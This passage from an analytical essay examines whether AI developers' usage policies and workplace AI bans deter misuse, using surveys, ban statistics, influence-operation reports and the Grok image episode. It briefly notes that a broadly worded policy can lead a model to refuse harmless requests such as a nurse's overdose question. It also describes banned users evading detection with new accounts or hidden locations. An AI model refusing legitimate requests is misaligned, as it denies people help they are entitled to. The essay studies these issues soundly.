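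The more widely accepted ban may have the smaller effect. Suppose 999 of 1,000 users accept the weapons ban, and the one who doesn't is the only one who wants a weapon. The ban has then stopped nobody. Suppose also that only 600 accept the cruelty ban, but 4 of the 10 who would otherwise have broken it comply because they think Anthropic is entitled to ask. The cruelty ban has then prevented more violations, though not necessarily more harm. The weapons ban is still worth having because it gives the company grounds to act.

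Researchers could test the effect of the cruelty ban. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that the company Searchable analyzed millions of messages that Americans sent to chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, between September 2025 and September 2026. About a third of users had been abusive at least once. More than half of the hostile messages came after the chatbot made a mistake, misunderstood the user or didn't follow instructions, and 8% came after it refused a request or lectured the user.

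Most of this looks like the frustration that Anthropic permits, so it doesn't show how many people would break the new rule. But the data end before Anthropic announced the ban in October, so they are a useful baseline. If sustained abuse of Claude fell over the following year while abuse of ChatGPT and Gemini did not, the ban would be a likely cause. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the written rule from the effect of Claude's ability to end a conversation, and check whether abusive users had moved to another chatbot.

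### What a private company can do

Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to manage what they build, while 71% wanted AI to be regulated, according to 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026). People who distrust a company may still think it can legitimately set conditions for using its product, but they are less likely to give it the benefit of the doubt when a rule seems strange.

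A company's claim to make rules rests partly on users having agreed to them and being free to leave. The agreement probably adds little to that claim, because few people read the terms and signed consent made little difference to the students Henle and colleagues studied. The freedom to leave matters more, but it matters less for someone whose business depends on one model.

Anthropic can also change its rules whenever it likes. According to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), the revision that took effect in November ended the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. A campaign worker could therefore have lost an account on November 11 for something no longer automatically forbidden a day later. This may look arbitrary, but people also expect a way to correct mistakes, so never changing a bad rule would be no fairer.

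Notice and reasons can make a rule change seem like a correction rather than a whim. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gave users five weeks' notice and explained, for example, that Anthropic had seen government propaganda offices and commercial firms run networks of fake accounts with Claude. It also mentioned customer feedback, as did Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* (2025). This gives users some voice, but the company decides whose feedback counts. Giving reasons probably helps, since *Effects of electronic mail policies on invasiveness and fairness* (Paschal, Stone and Stone‐Romero, 2009) found that justifying an email policy affected how fair people thought it was.

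The enforcement paragraph of Anthropic's policy doesn't promise suspected violators an explanation or describe an appeal. Research on social media provides some evidence that explanations help. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million posts on the discussion site Reddit and found that users who received an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have later posts removed. The explanations were not randomly assigned, so the moderators who wrote them may also have run better communities. If the explanations did help, they may have done so by teaching users the rules rather than by making the moderators seem more legitimate.

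Even if appeals don't increase compliance, they can correct wrongful bans. Suppose 100 of a million users are trying to do something dangerous, and a detector catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent users. It would flag about 1,090 people, of whom about 1,000 had done nothing wrong. Closing all those accounts without review would punish about 11 innocent people for each guilty one, and a biologist who lost access this way would have good reason to think the system unfair.

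Full explanations can also help people who break the rules avoid detection. If a company tells someone which message revealed their interest in a pathogen, that person can word the next one more carefully. The company could instead name the rule, let the user describe their work, and have someone who wasn't involved in the original decision review the case. Companies have much less reason to keep the details secret when they enforce a ban on cruelty.

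Hiding how a rule is enforced can also provoke objections. In June 2026, Anthropic planned safeguards that would covertly limit how well Claude Fable 5 could help develop competing AI models. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company agreed to make them visible after AI researchers objected. This change could address the complaint about secrecy without removing the restriction.

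A developer could test whether fairer enforcement changes behaviour by randomly splitting users who receive a warning into two equal groups. One group would get the standard message, and the other would also get a specific reason and a simple way to appeal. If 20% of the first group and 15% of the second broke the rules again within three months, about 900 users in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The developer would also have to look for people who had opened new accounts, because a message that led violators to switch accounts could otherwise look as successful as one that persuaded them to follow the rules.

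## Workplace AI rules and unapproved tools

An employee may accept that a company is entitled to ban public chatbots and still use one to finish a report on time. Obeying the ban takes the employee more time now, while any benefit goes to the employer later. Suppose pasting a client's file into a chatbot saves ten minutes of work, worth £5 to the firm, but carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a leak that would cost the firm £1 million. The expected loss is £10, so the firm is better off if the employee does the work by hand. But the employee has to work the extra ten minutes, and nobody can tell whether that prevented a leak.

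In Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, people who used AI assistants at work reported saving an average of 7.75 hours a week. Such estimates are rough, and Microsoft sells an AI assistant, but even a tenth of that would be about 46 minutes a week.

### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended largely on how much compliance would burden or benefit them personally. The researchers proposed that people have a limited "compliance budget", the effort they will put into following rules that slow their work, and that they comply less once the rules demand more than that.

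Suppose an employee will put up with losing 60 minutes a week to security rules, and that rules on passwords, encryption and file sharing already take 40. A chatbot ban that takes another 46 minutes brings the total to 86, which is over the limit. A rule that allows chatbots but requires staff to remove clients' names first might take only 15, for a total of 55. The employee could get back within the limit by ignoring the ban, or by obeying it and no longer encrypting files. In a study that measured only AI use, the second outcome would look like a success.

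The interviews don't measure the size of anyone's compliance budget. If researchers infer it from when people stop complying, the theory fits any result. An employer could test the theory by dropping an unrelated burden, such as monthly password changes, for a randomly chosen half of its staff and checking whether that half follows the AI rules more closely than the other half.

Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, analysed interviews with 126 employees and found that people saw security as conflicting with productive work. Some violations may help the employer. *Deviant Affordances* (2023) used interviews and experiments to study employees who reach their goals by using technology in ways that IT policy forbids. It found that these violations could improve job performance, and that an important condition was that employees saw no way forward within the policy.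 But job performance doesn't include the harm from a leak, which may be discovered much later or never.

### How many people use unapproved tools

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval. In September 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organisations about it and cited a figure of 71% for the share of UK employees who had ever used an unapproved consumer AI tool at work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The figure comes from the same Microsoft survey, for which the research company Censuswide questioned 2,003 employees in October 2025, and it includes people who used such a tool only once.

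Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,816 professionals in fields such as law, tax and compliance, and counted those who currently use unsanctioned tools. Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026) gives the figure for the government professionals in that survey. LexisNexis' *Future of Work Report 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,400 professionals and instead counted those who had used AI without approval.

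In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) directly asked employees who use AI at work how often they had "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". The survey covered 47 countries and ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Desmarais, 2025), so it is the oldest of the four.

| What respondents reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
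| Had ever used an unapproved consumer AI tool at work | 71% | Microsoft |
| Had used AI without approval | 53% | LexisNexis |
| Use AI tools that their organisation has not sanctioned | 34% | Thomson Reuters |
| The same, among government professionals | 27% | Butler |
| Had used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% of AI users | Gillespie and colleagues |
| Had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed | 56% of AI users | Gillespie and colleagues |

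Microsoft, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis sell AI tools to employers, so they have a reason to publicise high figures for the use of unapproved tools. Neither Microsoft's announcement nor Thomson Reuters' online report gives the exact question that was asked. KPMG, which advises companies on AI, helped fund the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, but university researchers designed and ran it and published the wording of the questions.

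Surveys that seem to measure the same thing can produce different results. The security company KnowBe4 found that 55% of UK employees admitted to using unapproved AI tools, according to TechRadar's *More than half of employees are using unapproved AI tools at work*. That is 16 points below Microsoft's 71%, a gap too large to be due to chance. Microsoft also says that 51% "continue to do so every week", but doesn't make clear whether this means 51% of all employees or 51% of the 71%. If it means the latter, only about 36% of all employees use unapproved tools weekly.

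A headline can also combine people who have used unauthorized tools with people who have only encountered them. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* describes a survey of 518 people by Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells AI tools for healthcare. Only 15% of the doctors and 19% of the administrators said they had used one themselves.

### Why high figures don't show that bans fail

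Most of the people in these surveys probably worked for organisations that had not banned generative AI. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, only 6% of employees reported a ban, while 41% reported a policy or guidance on how to use it, 34% reported neither, and 19% didn't know. A tool may be unapproved just because nobody at the company has assessed it yet.

Even under a ban, these totals don't show how many people would use AI without one, but Gillespie and colleagues do compare employees under different policies. Among those who use AI at work, violations such as uploading company information to public tools were most common under a ban (67%), followed by a policy that guides use (56%), uncertainty about whether there was a policy (38%) and no policy (33%). The researchers write that this suggests outright bans "may be ineffective".

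But the comparison leaves out everyone who doesn't use AI, including people who stopped because of the ban. The made-up figures below show how a ban could prevent most AI use and still produce the same percentages.

| | No policy | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 100 |
| Use AI at work | 60 | 15 |
| Use AI and commit a violation | 20 | 10 |
| Violators as a share of AI users | 33% | 67% |

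In this example, the ban halves the number of violators but doubles the share of AI users who commit violations. A ban also turns harmless requests into violations, but this can't explain the whole difference, because people can upload confidential files with or without a policy. Companies may also have introduced bans after discovering that their staff were uploading such files.

In the same survey, rules appeared to stop some people from using AI. Of the 27% of employees who never intentionally used AI at work, 14% said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed. They make up almost 4% of all employees, which is sizeable given that only 6% reported a ban. We can't calculate the effect of bans from these figures, because some of these employees may have worked at companies without a formal ban and some gave other reasons too. But a survey that covers only AI users would miss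 them.

### Workplaces with and without a policy

*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work. Of these, 103 said their employer had rules on its use, and 121 said there were no rules or that they didn't know of any. The most common rules required people to anonymise what they entered, prohibited them from entering personal information, or limited ChatGPT to documents below a certain level of confidentiality.

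| | Policy | No known policy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use, from 1 (less than weekly) to 4 (daily) | 2.46 | 2.52 |
| Average number of kinds of use | 3.31 | 2.66 |
| Correct answers about how ChatGPT handles data | 39% | 34% |

People with a policy used ChatGPT about as often as others but for more kinds of work. Nirschl and colleagues conclude that policies encourage more varied use by giving employees a framework for experimenting safely. The difference could also arise because companies where people already use ChatGPT for many tasks are more likely to write a policy, or because people who use it for many tasks are more likely to hear about one.

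Like the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, this one did not include people who had given up ChatGPT because of a policy, so the similar frequencies are little evidence that policies don't reduce use. The questionnaire also had no answer option for a complete ban and no question about whether people followed their employer's rules. The responses appear to date from early 2024, before many companies had bought a version of ChatGPT with stronger data protection.

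The policies seem to have taught people little about privacy. The two groups' scores on the eleven-question knowledge test differed by five percentage points, or about half a question. Across both groups, 90% of people wrongly believed that OpenAI's privacy policy guaranteed that personal information would be anonymised.

Among people without a policy, those more worried about privacy used ChatGPT less often (a correlation of −0.23), but among people with one, there was almost no relationship (−0.01). With groups of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, one explanation is that a policy reassures cautious employees, who then use the tool more than they otherwise would. In that case, a policy could make AI use safer without reducing it.

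In a healthcare survey reported in Black Book's *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots*, front-line staff in organisations with mature AI governance were 30% less likely to use generic AI tools at least weekly. The survey included only 136 front-line professionals, of whom 39% used such tools weekly, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare*. If half of them worked in organisations with mature governance, the rates would be about 32% in those organisations and 46% elsewhere, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. "Generic" tools also include Copilot, which may well be the approved tool at some hospitals.

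A company could run a better test of whether an approved tool reduces shadow AI. If it can't afford licences for everyone at first, it could choose at random which departments get them, then compare the use of public chatbots in departments with and without the tool. It needs the second group because AI use is growing anyway. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% in about two years. The company would also need an anonymous survey, because its logs wouldn't show use on personal phones.

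Approving a tool that people already use lowers the number of violations without changing what anyone does. A more useful measure than the number of violations is how much confidential text employees send to accounts the company's contract doesn't cover.

### When senior staff break the rule

Senior staff face the same deadlines as everyone else and may have less to fear from the people who enforce AI rules. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) covers a report by Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. In the report, 69% of top executives put speed before security when using AI, compared with 37% of front-line staff. According to the article, 48% of employees would keep using AI if their employer banned it.

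These figures are weak evidence that executives break more rules. Preferring speed is not a violation, and Teramind's own survey covered 300 security leaders, who can hardly represent front-line staff. Teramind says in *Shadow AI Has Become a Behavioral Data-Movement Risk* that its research builds on "external industry research", which may be the source of the employee figures. Human Resources Director also cites a survey by the security company BlackFog, in which 69% of presidents and top executives were comfortable with unsanctioned AI use among staff. If that figure is right, the leaders of many companies that ban AI tools don't much mind if staff ignore the bans.

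Employees who can tell from their managers' behaviour that a rule isn't taken seriously have less reason to expect punishment and a ready excuse for breaking it. Cram and colleagues pooled research on security policies and found that the belief that top management cared about security was one of the stronger correlates of compliance. Managers can also undermine a rule without breaking it. If one employee writes a report in an hour with a banned chatbot, another takes a day without it, and the manager praises only the faster one, the team learns that the company rewards speed more than compliance.

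Staff who see an executive testing a new tool with the IT department's permission may also think the executive is ignoring the ban, so it would help to announce such exceptions.

### Ban, block or supply a tool

A written ban costs almost nothing to issue, but the experiments outside the workplace suggest its effect would be modest. Asking Prolific workers not to use AI cut estimated use by about a quarter, and ICML's ban cut the share of reviews with signs of AI by about a fifth compared with a permissive policy. If a workplace ban did about as well, 45 to 48 of every 60 employees who use AI would keep using it. The effect could be larger because employees have more to lose than Prolific workers, or smaller because AI may save them time every working day.

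Butler writes that bans tend to push AI use out of view rather than eliminate it, but gives no data. The evidence from Prolific suggests that bans do some of both, since the request reduced AI use and also made people who used it less likely to admit it. If employees hide which tools they use, their employer can't supply a good substitute. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* notes that some people also hide AI use because they worry about seeming lazy or less capable, and it advises employers to make it safe to be open about AI.

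Adding a network block also makes a rule harder to break. On Prolific, small obstacles such as disabling copy and paste reduced AI use about as much as asking participants not to use AI. But David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools", and the agency recommends reducing shadow AI instead of trying to eliminate it.

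A company can block a website on its own network but not on an employee's phone. In a survey that APMdigest reported, 53% of IT decision-makers said that using personal devices for AI tasks at work was creating a security blind spot. The survey recorded their opinions and did not measure how much use moves after a block. Switching to a phone takes effort, especially for someone who wants to paste in a long contract, so a block probably stops some use and displaces the rest. Blocking a web address also won't stop people from using personal accounts on a platform the company has licensed. According to Teramind, 67% of AI activity in large companies runs through such accounts.

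Many people seem to use shadow AI for reasons other than lacking an approved tool, although the usual argument for supplying one is that they have nothing else. In Microsoft's survey, 28% said their company provided no approved option, while 41% said they used consumer tools because they were used to them at home. EMARKETER reports that among the health professionals in Wolters Kluwer's survey who had used unapproved tools, half did so to work faster, and about a third because an approved tool was missing or lacked the functions they wanted.

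Many people use both their employer's AI tools and others. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. In KnowBe4's survey, 27% supplemented their company's AI with tools that suited them better. An approved tool has to be about as good and as quick as the public ones, or people will keep using both.

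Suppose that 60 of 100 employees would use a public chatbot if nothing prevented them. If a block makes a third of them switch to their phones and the rest give up, 20 still use a public chatbot. An approved tool reduces the number equally if two-thirds of the 60 switch to it, and those 40 people still work with AI. If each saves 46 minutes a week, the company saves about 31 hours. But if only the third or so who lacked a suitable tool switch, 40 people keep using public chatbots, twice as many as under the block. Which option reduces shadow AI more therefore depends on the quality of the tool and on how many people would use their phones to get around a block.

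For most office work, an approved tool with a few narrow rules on which data people may enter and where still seems better than a ban. It uses up less of the limited effort employees will put into following rules, and it makes it harder for them to claim that a deadline left no alternative. Employers can then focus the rules on uses that might do damage, such as pasting medical records into a personal account. A ban makes more sense where a single leak would be disastrous and AI would save little time.

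The case for blocking is stronger for unapproved AI agents, which may need access to company email or files. The NCSC warned that an attacker who exploits a flaw in an agent could gain all the agent's data and privileges. An employee can easily move a chatbot conversation to a phone, but an agent that works inside the company's systems needs a login, which the company can refuse to provide.

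## Developers' usage policies and deliberate misuse

An employer can dismiss someone who sets up a forbidden agent, but an AI developer that catches a user misusing its model can usually do little more than close the account. Misuse is also harder to prevent than most shadow AI, because a fraudster wants to do what the usage policy forbids, while an employee who pastes a file into an unapproved chatbot is generally trying to get a job done.

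A usage policy could still prevent misuse by putting people off. The argument that it does so has four premises:

1. The would-be misuser knows that the developer forbids the use.
2. They expect the developer to notice.
3. They would lose more by being caught than they would gain from the misuse.
4. They can't simply carry on with a new account, another developer's model or a model on their own computer.

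Someone for whom all four are true has a good reason to refrain. Other people may refrain too, but because of their conscience or the criminal law rather than the developer's threat.

The last premise is easy to overlook because employees rarely have another job ready, but the argument is weaker without it. If a banned user can replace an account with an hour's work, a ban delays that user by only an hour, even if the developer catches every violation.

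### Knowing the rule and expecting to be caught

Fraudsters already know that fraud is forbidden, but a policy can inform users when a use is new or looks like ordinary business. Rijo reports that since November 12 Anthropic has banned using Claude to build networks of fake websites that sway search results and AI answers. A marketing agency might have regarded such sites as aggressive advertising. Because it has clients and a reputation to protect, a clear rule could change what it does.

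Whether a misuser should expect to be caught depends heavily on the kind of misuse. Developers can automatically compare uploaded pictures with a database of known child abuse images. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material. Matching produced 12,614 of them, while software that looks for previously unknown images produced only 2,018. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the same period, according to its page *Trust & transparency*. Written propaganda is much harder to recognise, because a journalist and a propagandist may both ask a model to make an article more persuasive.

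OpenAI catches some propagandists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes two operations whose accounts the company banned in October. The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

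The Russian operators don't seem to have worried much about being caught. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about their work, which gave OpenAI a description of the campaign. Either they thought nobody at the company would look, or they didn't mind losing the accounts. But OpenAI can report only on the groups it catches, so its reports leave out any that stayed away for fear of detection or hid more successfully.

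Someone who misuses a downloaded open-weight model has almost no reason to expect the developer to act against them, because the developer can't see the prompts. A victim, a social network or the police may notice the results, but they would do so whether or not the developer had a policy.

### What a misuser stands to lose

An employee earning £30,000 a year loses £7,500 if they are dismissed and spend three months out of work. A banned user loses a £20 subscription, some saved conversations and the time it takes to replace the account. A business whose product depends on one model could lose far more than either. Account bans therefore threaten established customers most and people with disposable accounts least, which is nearly the opposite of what a developer worried about misuse would want.

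Developers can make misuse riskier by reporting people to the authorities. Somebody who uploads child abuse images risks prison as well as a ban. Governments also ask developers for information about users, though not very often. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for data other than conversation content, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. But an operator working in Russia for a Russian organisation has little to fear from foreign police.

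The worst outcomes can also come from people who would not be deterred by the threat of losing an account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems detected a Canadian teenager's account in June 2025, and that the company banned it for violating the usage policy but did not contact the police. In February 2026, police say, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. But a person prepared to die has no reason to care about a chatbot account, so the value of detecting such users depends on what the developer does next and hardly at all on deterrence.

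Enforcement also costs the developer money. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors that customers who broke its rules had brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that tighter restrictions on them could slow its growth. The potential loss gives a developer a financial reason to be lenient, and gives customers who spend a lot some reason to expect leniency.

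The estimate of 5% to 7% shows that violations are common among paying customers, who are easier to identify than anonymous users and usually have more to lose. It isn't the share of Claude use that is misuse, because Anthropic's rules prohibit many harmless things, and if a customer spends $1 million and breaks a rule in one project, the whole $1 million may count toward the estimate.

### Carrying on elsewhere

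The premise that a banned user can't continue elsewhere is probably the weakest of the four. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who open new accounts after a ban, but it admitted in a letter to a Canadian minister that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

Organised groups also return after being banned. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, includes a case study headed "Recidivist Influence Activity". Its October 2025 report of the same title describes another returning group, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use in other companies' models. OpenAI added that it was increasingly finding groups that seemed to use several models. A ban from one developer still leaves such groups able to use other developers' models.

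OpenAI's publicity about past bans has not deterred everyone else either. In February 2026, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) announced a ban on accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported bans on two groups of accounts that probably came from China. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported a ban on another Russian group, and the October cases followed. These may all be different people. If so, they are evidence about general deterrence, because each group could have read about the earlier bans and used ChatGPT anyway. We can't tell how many others read about the bans and decided not to use ChatGPT.

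Developers also try to keep banned users from coming back. In August, OpenAI closed accounts linked to a scam operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar. It also doesn't offer its models in Russia, but the October operators gained access by hiding their location. Such measures make returning slower and more expensive, which matters most for people who weren't very committed.

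This evidence doesn't show what share of banned users return. Developers recognise only the returning users whose new accounts resemble their old ones, so they undercount. But their threat reports focus on unusually persistent groups. Developers could help by publishing, for each kind of violation, how many banned accounts they had linked to a new account within three months of the ban.

A developer that doesn't recognise banned users when they return can badly overestimate how much its bans reduce misuse. Suppose it bans 100 people for misuse. Fifty return under new accounts, 20 move to another company's model, 10 download an open-weight model and 20 give up. If the developer doesn't recognise the 50 who returned, misuse by the original 100 seems to have stopped completely. If it does recognise them, misuse seems to have fallen by half, but the true reduction is a fifth because only 20 people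 gave up.

The effect of displacing misusers depends on how much they needed that particular model. OpenAI said the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier. The groups could presumably have continued with a weaker model or with none, so the bans probably prevented little. Someone who needs one of the most capable models, for example to find new flaws in well-protected software, loses more when the developer bans them. Bans are therefore most useful where the best hosted models can do something dangerous that open-weight models can't yet do, and they become less useful as open-weight models catch up.

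### What ban counts measure

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. The table combines its latest figures with those from its January 2026 and August 2025 updates.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
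| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. A critic might conclude that the policy is failing, and the company might conclude that enforcement is working. The figures support neither view, because the total depends on detection as well as behaviour, as it did with invented court citations:

bans = forbidden accounts × chance of detection

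Suppose a stronger warning cuts the number of accounts that break a usage policy from 1 million to 500,000, while a new detector raises the chance of catching each one from 10% to 80%. Bans would rise from 100,000 to 400,000 even though half as many accounts broke the policy. There would be no bans if the policy deterred everyone or if nobody enforced it.

The counts also include accounts that broke Anthropic's terms of service or its rules on which countries may use Claude, so many of the 11.4 million may have involved no misuse. (The August 2025 page mentioned only the usage policy, so the first row may not be fully comparable with the others.) The figures count accounts, not people. If 100,000 people each open ten accounts and lose them all, the total is a million bans, even though nobody was deterred. Automated sign-ups could produce a jump like the one in 2026 without any change in how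 ordinary customers behave.

The number of people who appealed in the first half of 2026 was only about 3.5% of the number who lost accounts. Many of the others may have known they had broken the rules, but the rate would also be low if people found it easier to open a new account than to appeal. The rise in successful appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that its reviewers became more lenient. Either way, Anthropic itself judged at least 42,000 bans to be wrong, which is relevant to how fair users think enforcement is.

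To measure whether a rule deters misuse, a developer would have to keep its detection method constant. It could randomly sample conversations from each month before and after the rule change and run the same detector on all of them. If the newly banned use fell while similar permitted uses did not, the rule would be a plausible cause. To test its new ban on fake website networks, Anthropic could compare requests for them with ordinary requests to build marketing sites. It would still miss people who had moved to another model, but it would learn much more than it can from counting bans.

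### Few violations, most of the harm

Even a policy that deters many people may prevent little harm, because the people who do the most damage are often the hardest to deter. Suppose there would be 10,000 violations without the policy. Casual users would commit 9,000 of them, each doing 1 unit of harm. Opportunists, who break the rule if it is easy and seems safe, would commit 900, each doing 10 units. Determined misusers would commit the remaining 100, each doing 1,000 units. If the policy stopped half of the casual violations, 30% of the opportunistic ones and none of the determined ones, it would prevent about 48% of the violations but only about 6% of the harm.

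| Kind of user | Violations without the policy | Harm without the policy | Violations prevented | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 9,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Opportunistic | 900 | 9,000 | 270 | 2,700 |
| Determined | 100 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 118,000 | 4,770 | 7,200 |

The policy reduces violations by 48% but harm by only 6%. A technical measure that stopped 10 of the 100 determined violations would prevent 10,000 units of harm, more than the policy prevents by stopping 4,770 other violations.

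The figures are invented, and the result depends on how concentrated the harm is. If a determined violation did only 10 units of harm, the same policy would reduce harm by 38%. The smaller reduction seems more realistic for biological weapons or large cyberattacks, where one success could outweigh thousands of minor offences. The larger one may be closer for harassment or cheating, where many people each do a little damage.

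The result is also very sensitive to the zero in the third row. If the policy stopped 5 of the 100 determined violations, the harm it prevented would rise from 7,200 to 12,200. No survey or experiment could reliably distinguish 0% from 5% in such a small and secretive group, so developers can't rule out a valuable effect there, but they have no good evidence of one either.

### Grok and the limits of a written ban

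Harm can also come mainly from opportunists. In late December 2025, people on the social network X started asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. On January 3, Musk warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

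The requests continued. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's pictures that the chatbot had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Around January 9, X limited image requests on the site to paying subscribers, and The New York Times reported that the number of images then dropped sharply. A few days later, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. For a time afterwards, reporters could still get such images from Grok's separate app and website.

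This sequence suggests that the written rule and the threat did little compared with the technical limits, but other explanations are possible. Regulators in several countries had started to act, and the public outcry may have shamed some users into stopping. Restricting access to subscribers may also have worked partly by scaring users, since X knows more about people who pay. A picture of a woman in a bikini isn't obviously pornography, so some users could have thought the policy allowed what they were doing.

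Still, most of these users made little effort. They typed a sentence in public, under their own accounts, and the tool produced what they asked for. A written rule should be most likely to deter people like that, but these users could constantly see others doing the same thing without consequences. A small technical obstacle seems to have been enough to stop many of them, which fits the evidence from Prolific that obstacles reduce use at least as much as requests do.

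We don't know how many more images people would have made if xAI had had no policy. But people violated the policy, or came close, millions of times in less than two weeks, so a policy alone is not enough when the model complies with every request.

### What a policy does indirectly

Defenders of usage policies can reply that a policy can work without changing the mind of someone who wants to misuse a model, since it also affects what developers, models and business customers do.

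Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that developers often remove training data related to requests their policies forbid. Many also say they use human feedback to make models less likely to produce forbidden output. A model may therefore refuse a fraudster's request because of a policy the fraudster has never seen. Models can also act on a written rule they encounter while working, as the AI agents did when they stopped because a survey asked for no AI.

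These effects matter most for open-weight models, because a downloaded model still refuses some requests and still lacks whatever was left out of its training data. People with the right skills can train some of the refusals away, but that takes more effort than ignoring a licence, and restoring the missing knowledge is harder still.

However, models can refuse harmless requests too. Klyman notes that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for this problem. If a broadly worded policy leads a developer to train a model too cautiously, the model may refuse to answer a nurse's question about overdoses because of a rule meant to prevent poisonings.

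It is also unclear how much of this is due to the policy. A developer that had published nothing would presumably still train its models to refuse to help with nerve gas, because it would fear the consequences. The policy and the refusals may both follow from the same decision. A written rule probably matters more in doubtful cases, such as political persuasion, where the staff who train the model and the staff who investigate accounts need to agree on what is allowed.

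In the earlier example, suppose that refusals and bans stop 20 of the 100 determined violations. That prevents 20,000 units of harm, nearly three times as much as the policy prevented by dissuading people. But if the developer would have stopped 10 of the 20 without a written policy, only 10,000 of those units count as an effect of the policy. Someone who thinks usage policies are nearly useless and someone who thinks they are essential may disagree only about how much of the prevented harm is an effect of the policy.

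A policy also gives a developer grounds to close an account, which is useful even if the policy deters nobody. The developer could instead reserve the right to refuse service to anyone for any reason, but a published rule makes it easier to treat similar cases alike and to justify a decision to a court or a large customer.

Klyman also explains that developers make their policies legally binding by including them in terms of service or copyright licences. This matters little to an anonymous user but more to a business, which can be identified, has assets to lose and often has a legal department. A business may also control what many other people do with a model. If a company with 50,000 users checks their requests because its contract requires it to, the policy has affected those users even if none of them has heard of it. A large firm that downloads an open-weight model has similar reasons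 to respect the licence, since a former employee or a competitor could reveal a breach. Contracts don't guarantee compliance, however, as the share of Anthropic's revenue that came from rule-breaking customers shows.

Finally, ordinary people can learn from policies what a developer considers acceptable. This may influence someone who would never commit fraud but hasn't thought about whether to make a fake picture of a colleague. Few people read the policies themselves, so the influence probably comes mostly through news reports, refusals and workplace rules that copy the developer's wording. Nobody seems to have measured it. In the example, it would mainly affect the first two rows of the table, which account for most of the violations but little of the harm.

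### When the customer rejects the rule

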